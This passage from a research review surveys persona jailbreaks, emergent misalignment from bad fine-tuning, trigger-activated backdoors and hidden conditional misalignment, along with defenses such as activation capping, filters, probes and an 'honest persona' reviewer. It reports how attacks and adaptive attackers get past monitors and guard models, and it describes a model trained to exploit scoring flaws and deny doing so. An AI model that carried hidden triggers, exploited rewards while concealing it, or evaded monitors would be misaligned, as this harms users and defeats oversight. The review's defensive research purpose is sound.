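The researchers also fine-tuned models to give evil answers when a question began with a trigger, which was a rare word or short phrase. The training data included each of 500 questions twice, once with the trigger and an evil answer and once without the trigger and with a good answer. The next table shows how often harmful requests succeeded for each trained-in character and type of input.

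| Character from training | Input | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ordinary Assistant | Persona-aligned prompt | 1% | 0% |
| Evil | Persona-aligned prompt | 76% | 81% |
| Evil only after a trigger | Persona-aligned prompt with the trigger | 89% | 95% |
| Evil only after a trigger | Harmful request without the trigger | At most 5% | At most 3% |

The last row comes from refusal rates of 95% and 97%. In this experiment, harm occurred only when a model had been trained to have a bad character and the input appealed to that character. The ordinary models hardly ever responded to the prompts, and the models with a hidden evil character almost always refused until the trigger appeared.

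The trigger results are better evidence than the jump from 1% to 76%. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the data are harmless, and this could explain some of the jump, because the main comparison doesn't include a model fine-tuned on harmless data and tested on the same prompts. In the trigger experiment, the same model produced both the refusals and the harmful answers, so a general loss of refusals can't explain the difference.

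A character can be dangerous without being malicious, simply because it no longer considers whether an answer is appropriate. Persona-aligned prompts succeeded 72% of the time on the Llama model trained to make up facts and 56% of the time on the one trained to flatter. For Qwen, the figures were 81% and 45%.

The table doesn't cover ordinary jailbreaks, which work on models that haven't been trained to have a bad character. In the wrapper experiment by Chowdhury and colleagues, prompts with a role, a scene and a set of instructions got harmful answers from three such models about 80% of the time. Those prompts may create a disposition for one conversation that evil training creates permanently. Persona-aligned prompts contain less of a character, so they may work only when the model already has a bad one.

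Measurements inside Qwen are consistent with this explanation. Training examples that pushed activations further along the evil direction led to more evil answers after training. In the version with a trigger, the projection onto this direction stayed near its usual level until the trigger appeared, then rose along with the evil behavior. But these are correlations in one fairly small model, and the researchers did not steer along the direction to test whether it caused the harmful answers.

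### Where the villains come from

If prompts and training bring out the same characters, those characters should already exist in the model. Vetter and colleagues looked for the characters' origin by running a million web documents through the models and ranking the documents by how strongly they activated the features that cause misalignment.

The highest-ranked documents included fan-site descriptions of fictional villains, first-person accounts of abuse, and sarcastic opinion posts about politics. Jailbreak features also responded to texts about getting around restrictions. The models' developers haven't published their training data, so the team used an open collection of web text instead. The ranking shows what kind of text activates the features, but not which documents created them.

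The team then fine-tuned models on the highest-ranked documents, expecting they might cause misalignment. When the human-written texts were reformatted as answers to a user's question, at most 4.6% of the trained model's answers were misaligned, and about a third of that model's answers were incoherent. The team then had GPT-4o-mini write new questions and answers inspired by the same documents. Training on these raised misalignment in Gemma 3 to 10.4%, with most answers coherent. Training on new questions and answers based on random documents produced only 4.0%, so the villainous content mattered too.

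Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning ties a character from pre-training to the role of the assistant, rather than teaching the model a new one. Liu and colleagues' experiments with prompts suggest something similar. Reckless advice made Gemini misbehave when presented as an assistant's earlier answers, but hardly at all when the same words were presented as documents. In both training and prompts, text about bad behavior did little damage unless it was written as something the assistant would say.

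This parallel supports a common mechanism, but the researchers can't yet separate the effects of two differences between the useful training texts and the others. The useful texts had the form of an assistant's answers, and a language model had written them. Wang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on human-written data, including real insecure code, didn't strongly activate the toxic persona feature. Either difference could explain this result.

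### What training changes that a prompt does not

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) argues that bad training also damages a model's ability to play any character. The paper contrasts this with the persona selection model, in which training mainly gives the Assistant a darker character and leaves the model's other characters intact.

Researchers tested four large models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, in three versions: the original, one fine-tuned on insecure code and one fine-tuned on secure code. Each version played 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specializes in Himalayan plants. In every role, it rated 30 statements from a questionnaire about moral values, such as "all children need to learn respect for authority." It rated each statement ten times on a scale from 0 to 5.

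The characters' opinions became more extreme after insecure-code training. The share of GPT-4o's answers that were 0 or 5 was 19% before fine-tuning, 48% after secure-code training and 73% after insecure-code training. Insecure-code training also made the same character less likely to repeat its own answer, and a score for this consistency fell by an average of 75% across the four models. The score also fell by 60% after secure-code training, so most of the instability comes from fine-tuning on code in general.

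The damage was not a general loss of ability. Scores on a knowledge test showed no statistically detectable drop, and every version of GPT-4o looked up numbers in a table without mistakes under the same answering rules.

The researchers also measured how varied the characters were inside one of the models, Qwen3 235B. They recorded its activations for 1,000 character descriptions and calculated the participation ratio:

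PR = (Σλ_i)² / Σλ_i²

Each λ_i measures the variation among the characters along one direction. PR is 10 if the variation is spread equally over ten directions and 1 if it is all along one. Moving every character the same distance toward evil would leave PR unchanged. At the final layer, PR was 10.5% lower after insecure-code training than in the original model, a drop about 7 percentage points larger than after secure-code training. Averaged over all 94 layers, the two kinds of training differed by only about half a percentage point. The internal evidence for collapse is therefore weak, although it fits the change in the answers.

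The questionnaire provided the most direct comparison with a prompted character. When the original models played toxic characters, they rated care and fairness low. Most of the models trained on insecure code, answering without a role, rated nearly everything high, including care and fairness. If training had simply selected one of those toxic characters, the trained models' answers should have looked more like the role-play. Costa and Vicente accept that a darker Assistant and a general collapse can occur together. The toxic characters they tried also may not be the ones that training brings out.

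Training can also change what a model represents as true. Sturgeon and colleagues used a truth probe, a small classifier that separates true statements from false ones by their activations. They scaled its scores so that false statements average 0 and true ones 1. After Llama 3.3 70B became emergently misaligned, the scores of false statements that denied or excused historical atrocities rose by 0.28. When they fine-tuned the same model to play historical figures such as Darwin, the scores of the figures' mistaken beliefs rose by only 0.05.

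The models' behavior changed in the same way. In one test, the researchers inserted a false statement into the conversation as if each model had said it, then challenged the statement. The misaligned model stood by it 56% of the time, compared with 14% for the model trained on historical roles.

Ordinary training on a historical role was about as shallow as a prompt. A more thorough method, which also trains the model on a written description of the character's values, raised the figures' mistaken beliefs by 0.12, and the model defended them 62% of the time. How deeply a character changes a model may therefore depend as much on the kind of training as on whether training took place. The comparison is also imperfect because Darwin's errors about physics are very different from excuses for atrocities. Prompting the model to play someone who excuses atrocities would be a fairer match.

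Li and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that bad training installs a general evil persona. For each test question, they measured how far the original model's activations were from their average on the training questions:

distance = 1 − cos(activations for the question, average activations in training)

After fine-tuning on insecure code, models gave more evil answers to questions closer to the training data. The correlation between distance from that data and evil answers averaged −0.75 across four models. When the models were prompted instead, it was only −0.08 with an instruction to be evil and +0.43 with eight evil examples. The paper concludes that prompts and training work differently.

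The comparison is somewhat unfair because it used distances to the insecure-code data. Neither the instruction nor the examples contained that data, so there was little reason to expect the same pattern. Measuring the distance to the examples would be a better test of prompting. The correlation averaged −0.08 but ranged from −0.66 in one model to +0.69 in another.

The evidence that trained-in misalignment takes several forms is stronger. In the open model Olmo, training on bad medical advice and training on bad financial advice produced similar directions for misalignment, with a cosine of about 0.77. Training on insecure code produced a direction almost perpendicular to the medical one. Removing the medical direction from the medical model cut its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction from the same model raised them to 15.3%. A persona jailbreak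 could therefore resemble one kind of badly trained model and not another.

Some trained models don't have a consistent bad character. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of narrow harmful data, then tested how the resulting models behaved and described themselves. Some versions that gave harmful answers described themselves as misaligned, while others identified as aligned AI systems. A user can expose a prompted Hitler persona by asking its name, but a developer would learn little by asking one of these inconsistent models about itself.

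Prompted and trained-in bad characters seem to overlap partially. Prompts and bad training both activate features for bad characters, and both can move a model away from the Assistant persona. Bad training can also change what the model represents as true and how well it plays any character. A more decisive experiment would give one model the same evil character by prompting and by fine-tuning, then subtract the same direction in both cases. If that restored good behavior equally well in both, the remaining differences would matter much less for defense.

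### Bad behavior that waits for a cue

Fine-tuning on a small amount of good data can remove most trained-in misaligned behavior without fully reversing the change inside the model. Wang and colleagues started with a GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code. Fine-tuning it on about 120 examples of secure code cut misaligned answers to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice cut them to 0.5%, but the toxic persona feature remained more active than in the original model.

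Such a repair can leave a little misalignment that standard tests miss. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of ordinary helpful chat, after which it passed the usual tests. They then repeated the test questions with a system prompt telling the model to format its answer as Python code, which resembled the insecure-code data. The rate of misaligned answers rose tenfold, but only to 0.41%. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers under the same system prompt.

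Mixing harmless examples into the bad data was much less effective. When a fifth of the examples were insecure code and the rest were ordinary chat, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time. With the Python instruction, the rate was 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1.

The cue can also be a topic. The team trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model behaved well when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user said they were bored on a fishing trip.

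Dubiński and colleagues also qualify a result that Marks and colleagues cite in support of the persona selection model. Models trained on insecure code had seemed free of broad misalignment if users in the training data explicitly requested the code for teaching. But when test questions mentioned a class and a legitimate purpose, GPT-4.1 trained this way gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time. GPT-4o barely changed, at 0.3%. Giving an innocent reason for the bad code may stop the bad character from appearing in most conversations without removing it.

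Developers sometimes supply such a reason deliberately, which is called inoculation prompting. During training, they add an instruction that explains the bad behavior, hoping the model won't show it once the instruction is removed. The team tried this when training a model on harmless facts about Hitler's life, using an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. In nine of ten training runs, the model almost never claimed to be Hitler without the instruction, compared with 31% of the time after training without inoculation. With the instruction, it claimed to be him nearly every time.

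Some of these models also adopted the Hitler persona fairly often when the system prompt told them never to adopt an unexpected character. The wording was apparently close enough to the training instruction to trigger the persona. All of these tests used a distinctive answer format from the training data, and the results varied a lot between runs. They still suggest that an instruction to stay in character could backfire on a model with a hidden persona.

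In these cases, the harm depends on the input, but the user neither requested it nor did anything that would provoke it in a normal model. If a user mentions a fishing trip and this triggers a harmful response, the harm originates in the model, because the user wasn't attacking it.

Developers can often tell the cases apart by giving the same input to an earlier version of the model. If the earlier version gives the same harmful answer, the latest training didn't create the problem, and the prompt may be exploiting a weakness that many models have. If only the newer version gives it, the latest training is at least part of the cause. A persona-aligned prompt to an evil-trained model wouldn't get a harmful answer from the earlier version, and presumably neither would the fishing question, but the person who sent the persona-aligned prompt was trying to get something harmful. That case is both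 an attack by the user and a fault in the model, so developers would still have reason to watch for the attacker after fixing the training.

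## Which defenses hold up better, and at what cost

Activation capping, Anthropic's filters and HARC all substantially reduced successful attacks in their developers' tests. But those tests differed in their attacks, models and methods of judging answers, so we can't tell from the published figures which defense is best.

### Why a lower success rate may not mean a better defense

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, point out that researchers calculate attack success in several ways. Some average over all attempts, while others count a request as answered if any attempt works. An attack that works 10% of the time scores 10% by the first method and about 65% by the second if the attacker gets ten independent attempts.

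The number of attempts matters even without a jailbreak. When Luo and Han sent plain harmful requests to Vicuna, an older open model, 58% got a harmful answer within 5 attempts and 98% within 80.

Judges can disagree just as much. In *Steering Externalities* (2026), Xiong, He and colleagues measured how often Llama 3 8B refused harmful requests from one standard test. The rate was 25% according to one automatic judge and 86% according to another. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a human annotator found harm in 494 of 618 answers, while the automatic graders found it in 402. That sample deliberately included many hard cases, so the usual gap is probably smaller.

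The success of persona attacks depends heavily on the model's age. Luo and Han tried three well-known persona prompts, which worked on 95% to 100% of requests to Vicuna but on at most 1% of requests to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The newer models were more likely to answer the requests without a persona prompt. They then dropped persona attacks from their tests of 15 defenses, so their comparison, one of the most careful available, doesn't directly test defenses against these attacks. Newer persona prompts can still work on the same models. Those in *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (2025) cut GPT-4o's refusals of harmful requests from 99.2% to 0.8%.

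It is also hard to compare how often defenses make a model refuse harmless questions. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defenses, tested 16 defenses on Llama 3.1 8B. The undefended model refused 8.0% of harmless questions, and with defenses the rate ranged from 5.2% to 100%. A filter called Prompt Guard refused all of them. Luo and Han combined a filter of the same name with another one, and the pair refused only 1.2% of harmless questions from the same test. Different versions or settings might explain the gap.

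### The same attack against different defenses

A few studies avoid these problems by testing different defenses against the same persona attack. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) compares such defenses inside two open models, Falcon-Mamba 7B and Mistral 7B. A small detector first checked each prompt for harmful content. If it found any, the researchers strengthened the refusal direction, suppressed the direction that the role-play text had added, or did both. The table gives the attack success rates.

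| Change to the activations | Role-play attack on Falcon-Mamba | Stronger persona attack on Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 97.0% |
| Strengthen refusal | 38.0% | 77.0% |
| Suppress the persona | 79.5% | 96.0% |
| Both | 17.5% | 5.0% |

Suppressing the persona alone did almost nothing, which is a problem for the simplest argument for persona defenses, that a model will refuse again once the character is gone. Strengthening refusal alone wasn't enough either. Falcon-Mamba often began with a disclaimer, then drifted back into character and gave the harmful answer. Refusals apparently lasted only when the persona was also suppressed.

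The combination worked only in part of the network. In Mistral, the persona and refusal directions were almost at right angles in each attention layer's output. In the running total of all the layers' outputs, their cosine similarity was 0.76, so removing the persona there also cancelled the push toward refusal, and the attack succeeded every time. This suggests that a developer can separate refusal from the persona by intervening in the right part of the network, which is encouraging for persona-invariant refusal.

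The results are less useful for building a practical defense. Bosco and Srinivasan took the persona direction from the attack they were testing, and they say the fix does not generalize. On a milder role-play attack, the combination only lowered Mistral's rate from 86.0% to 51.0%. The harm detector also controlled when the defense acted, so the experiment did not test a defense that responds to the persona alone.

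Bosco and Srinivasan tested a much simpler content defense, which used the same detector to trigger a fixed refusal message, and found no difference in attack success between this and strengthening refusal. A fixed message might even do better against role-play, since the model can't drift back into character. On a set of especially difficult harmless questions, both methods raised refusals from 32.5% to about 47%.

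Developers without access to a model's internals can put a defense in the system prompt. *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* compares an instruction not to adopt a bad persona, an instruction to put safety first, and a rewording of the attacker's persona text. The next table shows how often two models refused harmful requests under the persona attack.

| Defense | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
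|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| Instruction about personas | 5.0% | 48.5% |
| Instruction about safety | 18.5% | 16.2% |
| Rewording the persona text | 30.2% | 26.7% |

The instruction about safety worked better on the smaller model, and the instruction about personas worked much better on the larger one. A second set of requests produced the same reversal. So the ranking depends on the model, even when the attack and the measure stay the same. No defense came close to restoring the refusal rate of about 99% that both models had without the attack.

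Other persona defenses in the prompt also help only somewhat. In *Persona Jailbreaking in Large Language Models* (2026), examples of the original persona slowed a gradual attack but did not stop it. A plain warning worked better until the attack grew past a certain point. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), giving a model the persona of a safety monitor raised refusals of attacks from 53.2% to 70.9%, but expert personas can also make a model less accurate. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) proposes fine-tuning a safe role into the weights instead, partly because earlier studies found that positive personas in a prompt gave limited protection.

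Content monitors have trouble with attacks that build up over a conversation. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a monitor that checked 6,000 conversations for harmfulness after every turn. It caught only 12.11% of the 2,526 successful jailbreaks and raised false alarms in 15.1% of the other conversations, so an alarm was slightly more likely when the attack had not succeeded. The paper's explanation is that persona and role-play attacks consist of polite turns, each harmless on its own. A persona monitor should have an advantage in such conversations, but there seems to be no published test of one on the same set.

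Monitoring harmfulness inside the model may help less than earlier results suggested. Zhao and colleagues found that a model's harmfulness signal can survive a jailbreak. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reproduced this with a probe that flagged 79% of the harmful jailbreak prompts a model had answered, using a threshold set on ordinary harmless prompts. But at the same rate of false alarms, monitors did no better than the model's own refusals. Part of the probe's apparent advantage must therefore have come from flagging harmless prompts worded like jailbreaks.

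A monitor that recognizes harmful requests well in general can also be bad at finding the ones that succeed. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) found that harmful prompts that succeeded tended to get lower internal harmfulness scores than those that failed, so the scores identified successful prompts worse than chance.

### Attackers who know the defense

Researchers often test a defense only against attacks that existed before it. An adaptive attacker knows about the defense and keeps revising the attack until it works. According to *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) used automated searches and human attackers to get past 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection (instructions an attacker hides in text that the model reads). This result is a good reason to distrust any defense that has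 been tested only against fixed attacks.

Content defenses have been tested the most against attacks that adapt to the defense. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran an automated search that took each defense into account. An unprotected Vicuna gave harmful answers to 74% of requests, and adding a separate guard model that checked both the prompt and the answer lowered this to 3%. A second attacker, a language model that revised its own prompts, got past the guard 19% of the time with about a thirtieth of the search budget. The 3% figure therefore applies only to the first attacker, and a deployed system would face others.

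In the same study, a probe on Vicuna's own activations blocked 89% of plain harmful requests but none of the prompts from the first search. This supports one argument for content defenses, that a checker outside the model is harder to affect than the model itself. Anthropic's much more heavily trained probes did far better against human attackers, so not every probe fails this way.

Stronger attackers also get past stronger filters. In *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025), an attack that repeatedly rewrote the request still succeeded over half the time against a Llama model protected by either of two ready-made classifiers. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), the strongest attack evaded Anthropic's deployed classifiers on most of 25 test prompts, and the model lost little of its ability. This weakens the argument that even an evaded filter is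 useful because the evasion makes the model's answers worse.

The other two kinds of defense have much less evidence behind them. Lu and colleagues (capping), Chua and colleagues (HARC) and Li and colleagues (Persona-Invariant Alignment) didn't test their defenses against attacks designed to defeat them. An attacker who knew about capping could look for a compliant character close to the Assistant, and enough jailbreaks already survive capping to suggest that such characters exist. Nobody has shown that these defenses are weak against informed attackers, but their low attack success rates aren't comparable with those of filters that have faced such attackers.

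### Side effects of changing a model's activations

Capping and other steering methods change activations that may also affect refusal. Xiong and colleagues studied steering that a developer might add for ordinary reasons. They found a direction for compliance using 100 harmless instructions, each paired with the start of a refusal and the start of a helpful answer. They found a direction for JSON output by comparing requests with and without an instruction to answer in JSON.

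Both steering directions worked as intended. Compliance steering cut Gemma 7B's refusal rate on harmless requests from 18% to 1%, and JSON steering raised Llama 2 7B's share of valid JSON answers from 61% to 74%. But both also made models more likely to answer harmful requests. Without any jailbreak, compliance steering raised the rate of harmful answers from 2% to 38.5% in Llama 3 8B, and JSON steering raised it from 0% to 11.5% in Llama 2.

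Steering also made existing jailbreaks more effective. The table gives the success rates of three automated attacks on Llama 2. Each attack could revise its prompts in response to the steered model's answers but had no access to the steering.

| Attack | No steering | Compliance steering | JSON steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoP (400 requests) | 77% | 95% | 88.75% |
| PAIR (50 requests) | 10% | 20% | 14% |
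| TAP (50 requests) | 20% | 34% | 26% |

The compliance result isn't very surprising, since that direction is the reverse of one for refusal. The JSON result is more worrying because the developer changed only the format. But the PAIR figures for JSON steering reflect a difference of two successes out of 50, so the larger CoP test is much better evidence.

Xiong and colleagues think that steering changes the first few tokens of the answer, where the model starts either to refuse or to comply. Their measurements fit this, since the differences between steered and unsteered models were largest at those tokens. Steering can also change how harmful a request appears inside the model. If w is the direction for harmfulness, adding αv to the activations h changes the harmfulness score to

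w · (h + αv) = w · h + α(w · v)

The score falls whenever α is positive and w · v is negative, even if v has nothing to do with safety.

The team undid most of the damage from compliance steering by building refusal of harmful requests into the steering direction. They paired 50 harmless instructions with compliance and 50 harmful ones with refusal. When steered with this direction, Llama 3 gave harmful answers to plain requests 5% of the time, compared with 36% for compliance steering in the same test and 4% for no steering. Under the CoP attack, the rates were 76% with the new direction, 93% with compliance steering and 73% with no steering. The new direction didn't make the model safer than it was without steering.

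Persona steering can also improve safety by accident. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested a method that adds the direction for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and removes it afterward. The direction already supplies the trait during training, so the weights need to change less to produce it. In Qwen 2.5 7B, steering against hallucination cut attack success from 72.3% to 4.4%, although the model still hallucinated a lot. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data seems to have weakened refusal, so part of the drop in attack success probably came from offsetting that effect.

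Steering against flattery had smaller effects, and their direction depended on the test. In Llama 3.1 8B, attack success rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on one safety test, while harmful compliance fell from 8.5% to about 6.5% on another. General knowledge scores changed little, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the effects. Each figure comes from one run, and the small differences may be noise.

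The effect of an edit can also depend on the rest of the prompt. When Chowdhury and colleagues steered against the closing instructions of a role-play prompt, the rate of harmful answers fell by 10.9 to 35.0 percentage points if the prompt had no persona text. With persona text, the same kind of edit raised it by 1.6 points in Llama. None of these studies tested capping, but they show that a developer should test its effect on safety as well as ability, and under several kinds of prompt.

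### A second persona that reviews the first

Developers can also use a persona as a monitor. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a second, "honest" persona to review a model's answers. They stored this persona in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that software can switch on and off. The adapter is off while the model answers, so it can't make the answer worse. The software then switches it on, and the honest persona writes a review that ends in a pass or a fail.

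Dietz and colleagues tested the method on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that researchers had trained to exploit invented flaws in how its answers were scored, and to deny doing so. For example, it mentioned countries' populations where they were irrelevant because it had learned that the scoring favored this. A reader would see an odd detail but no sign of a hidden motive.

The honest persona flagged 96.6% of the answers that exploited a flaw and correctly passed 95.3% of the others. Without the adapter, the model never reported that it had exploited a flaw. An ordinary Llama model that reviewed the same answers caught 46.1% of the exploits. The method's overall accuracy was the same when the researchers left all examples of this kind of misbehavior out of the adapter's training, so the honest persona could detect it without having been trained on it. But it learned to detect invented statistics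 only when its training covered them.

These results matter for harm that nobody requested, because the reviewer can catch bad behavior even when the subject is harmless. But the fault here was trained into the model, and nobody has tested whether the honest persona would notice reckless advice from a character created by a prompt.

The team also tried to jailbreak the reviewer, the honest persona, in Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 27B, using an automated attacker to seek a harmful answer from the main model that the reviewer would pass. The reviewer never failed in 30 attempts aimed only at the main model. When the attacker targeted the reviewer directly, it succeeded after about four attempts on average, usually with role-play. Adding one sentence about jailbreaks protected Qwen's reviewer for 50 attempts, but similar changes didn't help Gemma's.

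The second persona can survive an attack that changes the first, but it is still vulnerable to persona attacks because it runs on the same network and reads the attacker's text. An outside filter avoids the weakness of sharing that network, but it has no access to the model's internal information about its own motives.

### Five questions for each kind of defense

Most persona defenses require access to a model's internals, which limits who can use them. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes a drift detector that compares each prompt with reference texts, so a company can use it with a model it reaches only through an outside service. The detector is designed to catch drift within a session rather than attacks.

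The table compares the three kinds of defense on the evidence so far.

| Question | Content defenses | Persona defenses | Persona-invariant refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it stop requested harm? | Mostly, if the subject is on the list and the wording is plain | Partly: capping removed about half or more of harmful answers in two models | Mostly, in tests of HARC and Persona-Invariant Alignment on open models |
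| Does it stop harm nobody requested? | No evidence for harmless subjects | Limited evidence: a few replayed conversations with capping, and hidden misbehavior caught by an honest persona | No evidence |
| Does it preserve harmless role-play? | No separate evidence, though the best filters refuse little ordinary traffic | Limited evidence: a capped model still played its role in one tracked conversation | Yes, on one role-play test of Persona-Invariant Alignment; no evidence for HARC |
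| Does it need access to the model's internals? | No for separate filters, yes for probes and circuit breakers | Yes for capping and honest personas, no for system prompts and text-based drift detectors | Yes, to train the model |
| Does it resist an attacker who knows the defense? | Partly: the best filters take effort to defeat, but attackers have defeated them | No evidence for capping; attackers defeated the honest persona quickly in one model | No evidence |

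Content defenses have the better record against requested harm, mainly because they have survived much harder tests. Persona-invariant refusal has comparable success rates, but on easier tests, and it has the best evidence on role-play. Only persona defenses have any evidence on unrequested harm, and that evidence is limited. A developer worried about both kinds of harm would therefore want to combine defenses, though this helps less if they fail on the same attacks.

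### How much a second layer adds

In an example with invented figures, an attacker makes 1,000 attempts on an unprotected model, and 800 succeed (80%). With a persona defense alone, 320 succeed (32%), and with an output filter alone, 40 succeed (4%).

The persona defense lets through 40% of the 800 attacks that would otherwise work, and the filter lets through 5%. If their failures are independent, both fail on 40% × 5% = 2% of those attacks, which leaves 16 successes, or 1.6% of all attempts. If the failures are not independent, the success rate could be anywhere from 0%, if the persona defense stops all 40 attacks that get past the filter, to 4% of all attempts, if it stops none of them.

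Alotaibi and Ahmed give the general formula for the share of attacks that get past two defenses:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of attacks that get past the persona defense alone and the filter alone, and ρ is the correlation between their failures. With p₁ = 0.4 and p₂ = 0.05, a correlation of only about 0.28 lets 5% of attacks past both defenses, the same share as the filter alone. A fairly weak tendency to fail on the same attacks would therefore make the persona defense useless as a second layer.

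The failures of a persona defense and an output filter may be only weakly correlated, since filters handle plainly worded persona jailbreaks well. But an attacker can also disguise the wording, and no study seems to have measured how often the two defenses fail together.

The formula also assumes that both defenses receive the same text. In practice, the persona defense changes the answer that the filter checks, so the combination could do better or worse than the range in the example. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked working combinations on Vicuna, none of the four pairs did better than its stronger member alone. A stack of six weak defenses let through 57% of attacks. The prediction from separate tests was 47%, and the best single defense let through 65%.

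Adding layers also increased refusals of harmless requests. The unprotected model refused 8% of one harmless set. Based on separate tests, Alotaibi and Ahmed expected it to refuse 60% with the six weak defenses and the guard model combined, but it refused 83%. With the same defenses, it refused all but two of the 400 harmless prompts in a harder set.

Luo and Han had better results with well-chosen filters. A pair of input filters cut attack success by an average of 82.3%, a pair of output filters cut it by 83.7%, and all four together cut it by 94.6%. If the two pairs had failed independently, the combined reduction would have been roughly 97%, so their failures overlapped somewhat, but combining them was still worthwhile. With all four filters, measured answer quality fell by 7.8%, only slightly more than with either pair alone. The attacks were not designed to defeat the filters, which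 may explain much of the difference from Alotaibi and Ahmed's results.

### What a fair trial would contain

A fair comparison would test all three kinds of defense on the same models, with the same harmful requests and number of attempts. At least one model should be recent, since old persona prompts no longer work on many recent models. Each request should be tried with an assigned role, with a gradual change over a conversation and with a long run of examples, and some attempts should disguise the wording.

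The trial would need harmless prompts with the same role-play wording, such as a villain's monologue that reveals nothing dangerous. Researchers should adjust the defenses until they all refuse the same share of these prompts, then compare how much harmful content each one lets through. Otherwise a defense could look better just because it refuses more role-play. Raters should also judge whether the model still plays its characters well.

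Researchers could measure harm that nobody requested by asking a model innocent questions about health, money or loneliness after a jailbreak has worked. Judges would assess whether the advice was sound. Tracking the model's persona state during the same conversations would show whether bad advice comes with a change of character.

The attackers should have equal time but different amounts of knowledge about the defense. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) is a useful model. It tests a filter that allows only requests that fit an AI agent's assigned job, against attackers with three levels of knowledge. The filter blocked over 90% of attacks in most conditions, and over 85% when the most capable attacker had the exact list of allowed requests. Attackers who knew the filter existed gained nothing more from knowing which model ran it. A trial of persona defenses could similarly compare attackers who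 know only that a defense exists with attackers who also know which direction it controls.

Researchers should test each defense alone and in combination, and attack the combinations directly instead of predicting their strength from separate results. People who don't know which defense was used should check a sample of the automatic judge's decisions. To distinguish a 4% success rate from a 1.6% rate with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, researchers would need about 740 independent attempts per condition.
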